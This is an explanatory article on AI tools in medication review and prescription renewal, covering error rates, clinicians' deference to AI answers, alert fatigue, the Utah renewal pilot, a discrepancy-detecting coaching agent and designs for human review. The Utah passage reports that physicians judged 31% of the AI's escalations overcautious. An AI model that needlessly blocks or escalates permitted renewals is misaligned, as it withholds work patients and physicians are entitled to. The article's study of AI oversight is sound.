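The AI flagged all 206 patients who the clinician decided had a problem that needed action, along with 12 of the 71 who needed nothing. But it got everything right, including the proposed action, for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%). Of its 178 failures, 25 were factual mistakes, such as claiming that a heart drug contained an opioid, and the other 153 came from misjudging the context.

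Several of these failures came from differences in meaning. One woman had two prescriptions for the blood pressure drug ramipril, for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The AI took the second for a duplicate and recommended stopping it, whereas a British GP would read the two entries as one dose. She needed both because her dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet contains that amount.

Another patient, an 80-year-old with heart failure and documented frailty, had stopped four heart drugs nine months before. The AI treated these as omissions and recommended restarting all four. The clinician considered this inappropriate for someone so frail. The coded record showed that the drugs were missing from her current list but not why.

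The clinician estimated what would have happened if a doctor had followed the AI's advice without checking it. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm, because the AI recommended stopping verapamil immediately without recognising that the patient needed it to control their heart rate.

The model dates from August 2025, and current models would probably do better. It also could not look anything up or ask for more information, as an agent could.

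#### Agreeing with the answer on the screen

The clinician saw the AI's answer while judging each patient, which seems to have influenced the judgments. Normand and colleagues used the AI's inconsistency across repeated runs to estimate the size of this influence. The AI repeated its first answer 96.4% of the time for patients it had initially flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had not.

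Suppose the clinician's judgments had been independent of the particular answer on the screen. The two should then have agreed about as often as the AI agreed with itself:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 ≈ 87.8%

They actually agreed on 95.7% of patients, 7.9 percentage points more. Normand and colleagues call this the minimum size of the effect. It is an indirect estimate from one clinician, and a better test would have a second clinician judge the same records without seeing the AI's answers. Still, it suggests that reviewers approve the AI's answers partly because they have seen them. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a similar warning in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add up rather than cancel out.

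#### False alarms

Clinicians who see many false warnings may start to dismiss the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Normand and colleagues found that only 12 of the AI's 218 flags (6%) were false, but they had deliberately chosen many high-risk patients. In an ordinary practice, most patients may need no change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a real problem. An AI that flags all of them, and 17% of the other 900, produces 253 flags, about 60% of them false.

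In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, the AI passed 28% of requests to a physician without recommending renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it would also let through some requests that needed a doctor, unless the company can tell which escalations are unnecessary. These figures don't measure how often physicians ignored a necessary escalation because of the unnecessary ones.

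### Comparing what patients say with their records

An AI that talks to patients regularly could notice discrepancies between appointments. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, who work for the health company Verily, built a system that keeps the patient's account and the FHIR record apart. Many AI memory systems overwrite an old fact with the user's latest statement. Here, the AI compares each new statement with the record and puts it into one of four classes:

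| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The patient mentions a drug that is on the list |
| Contradiction | The patient has stopped a drug that the record shows as active |
| Gap | The patient takes a drug that the record does not mention |
| No clinical relevance | The patient wants to walk 8,000 steps a day |

The instructions also tell the AI to give less weight to old entries where age matters. A medication list from two years ago may well be out of date, while an allergy recorded that year probably still applies.

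The system, which ran on GPT-4o, found 84.4% of the discrepancies that the researchers had planted. When it first had to extract the statements from a conversation, it lost some of the clinical details it needed, and Pugh and colleagues reported a resulting drop of 13.6%. The conversations combined real coaching messages with synthetic medical problems, and no clinician had confirmed which discrepancies were dangerous. The detection results are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that patients would be safer.

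It is sensible to keep the patient's account separate from the record because either can be wrong. A patient who says she has stopped her blood thinner may have confused it with another tablet. An agent that overwrote the record would hide the disagreement from the next doctor, who could have settled it by asking a question.

### Which step should wait for a person

An agent working on a record reads the data, recommends an action, and then writes to the record, for example by placing an order. The guidance on annual wellness visits, which Medicare updated in November 2026, separates some of this work from the final decision. According to Seugling, AI may collect histories, reconcile medication lists and draft a prevention plan, but a clinician has to review each one.

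The best time to require a person's approval is just before the agent writes to a record. The person can still discard a mistake then, but once the entry is written, a pharmacy may supply a drug based on it and other systems may copy it. If a person also had to approve every field the agent read, there would be little reason to use the agent.

It seems reasonable to require approval before an agent starts, stops or alters a drug, and to consider giving it more freedom with unchanged renewals. In the Montreal trial, each change to a patient's usual drugs was associated with 5% higher odds of injury, and each new drug with 9% higher odds. Sicker patients have more changes, so the changes may not have caused all of the extra injuries.

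Even unchanged prescription renewals are disputed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each one requires a clinical reassessment, because patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied, in effect, that ordinary practice often falls short of this. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, with limited review of each patient's recent results. This is a fair point about the standard an AI has to beat, but it is also a reason to improve how doctors review these requests.

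The Office has since proposed different rules for different drugs. It wants to remove the heart rhythm drug flecainide from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, with any worrying answer going to a physician, and would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The AI could not renew short courses of prednisone, and long-term users would need a visit after 60 days. To apply the prednisone rule, the AI would have to distinguish between these uses, since "prednisone" can mean a brief course for a flare-up or, as for the VA patient with the brain injury, a daily replacement for a vital hormone.

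### What the reviewer has to see

Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer can detect the mistake. Suppose an agent reads a D-dimer of 400 in D-dimer units as if it were in fibrinogen equivalent units (FEU), and writes "D-dimer normal, clot unlikely, no scan needed". The reasoning would be correct if the D-dimer were normal. A doctor who sees only that sentence can check whether a normal D-dimer makes a scan unnecessary, but cannot tell that the result was abnormal.

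| | Agent's summary | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Normal" | 400, as the laboratory sent it, and any conversion the agent made |
| Unit | Not shown | ng/mL, with a warning that the type of unit is missing |
| Source | "Outside laboratory" | The laboratory's name and its own cut-off |
| Date | "Recent" | When a nurse drew the blood |

The laboratory's cut-off would be about 250 in its own units, so a doctor who saw it beside the 400 would notice the problem immediately. The display has to flag missing information, since people rarely notice a missing field and a link to the chart may not supply it. If the agent reports that it found no result, the reviewer needs to see which hospitals, codes and dates it searched.

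The physicians who reviewed renewals in Utah's pilot were similarly limited because they relied on the information the AI had gathered. They also worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who received a drug that another doctor had stopped might not have known there was anything to report.

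Once physicians no longer approve each renewal in advance, a pharmacist may be the first person to see it. Healthesystems says that AI renewals are labeled and that pharmacists can refer any renewal with this label to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who knows the patient may well catch a mistake, but one who has only the dispensing history sees much the same data as the AI.

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to a test queue, such as a missing unit or a stopped drug marked as active, and counting how many they find. It could also have reviewers judge some real cases from the original records before they see the agent's conclusion. If reviewers find 12 of 40 planted errors, the approval step misses about 70% of errors like those, and the hospital can change what the review screen shows before it lets the agent handle more patients.
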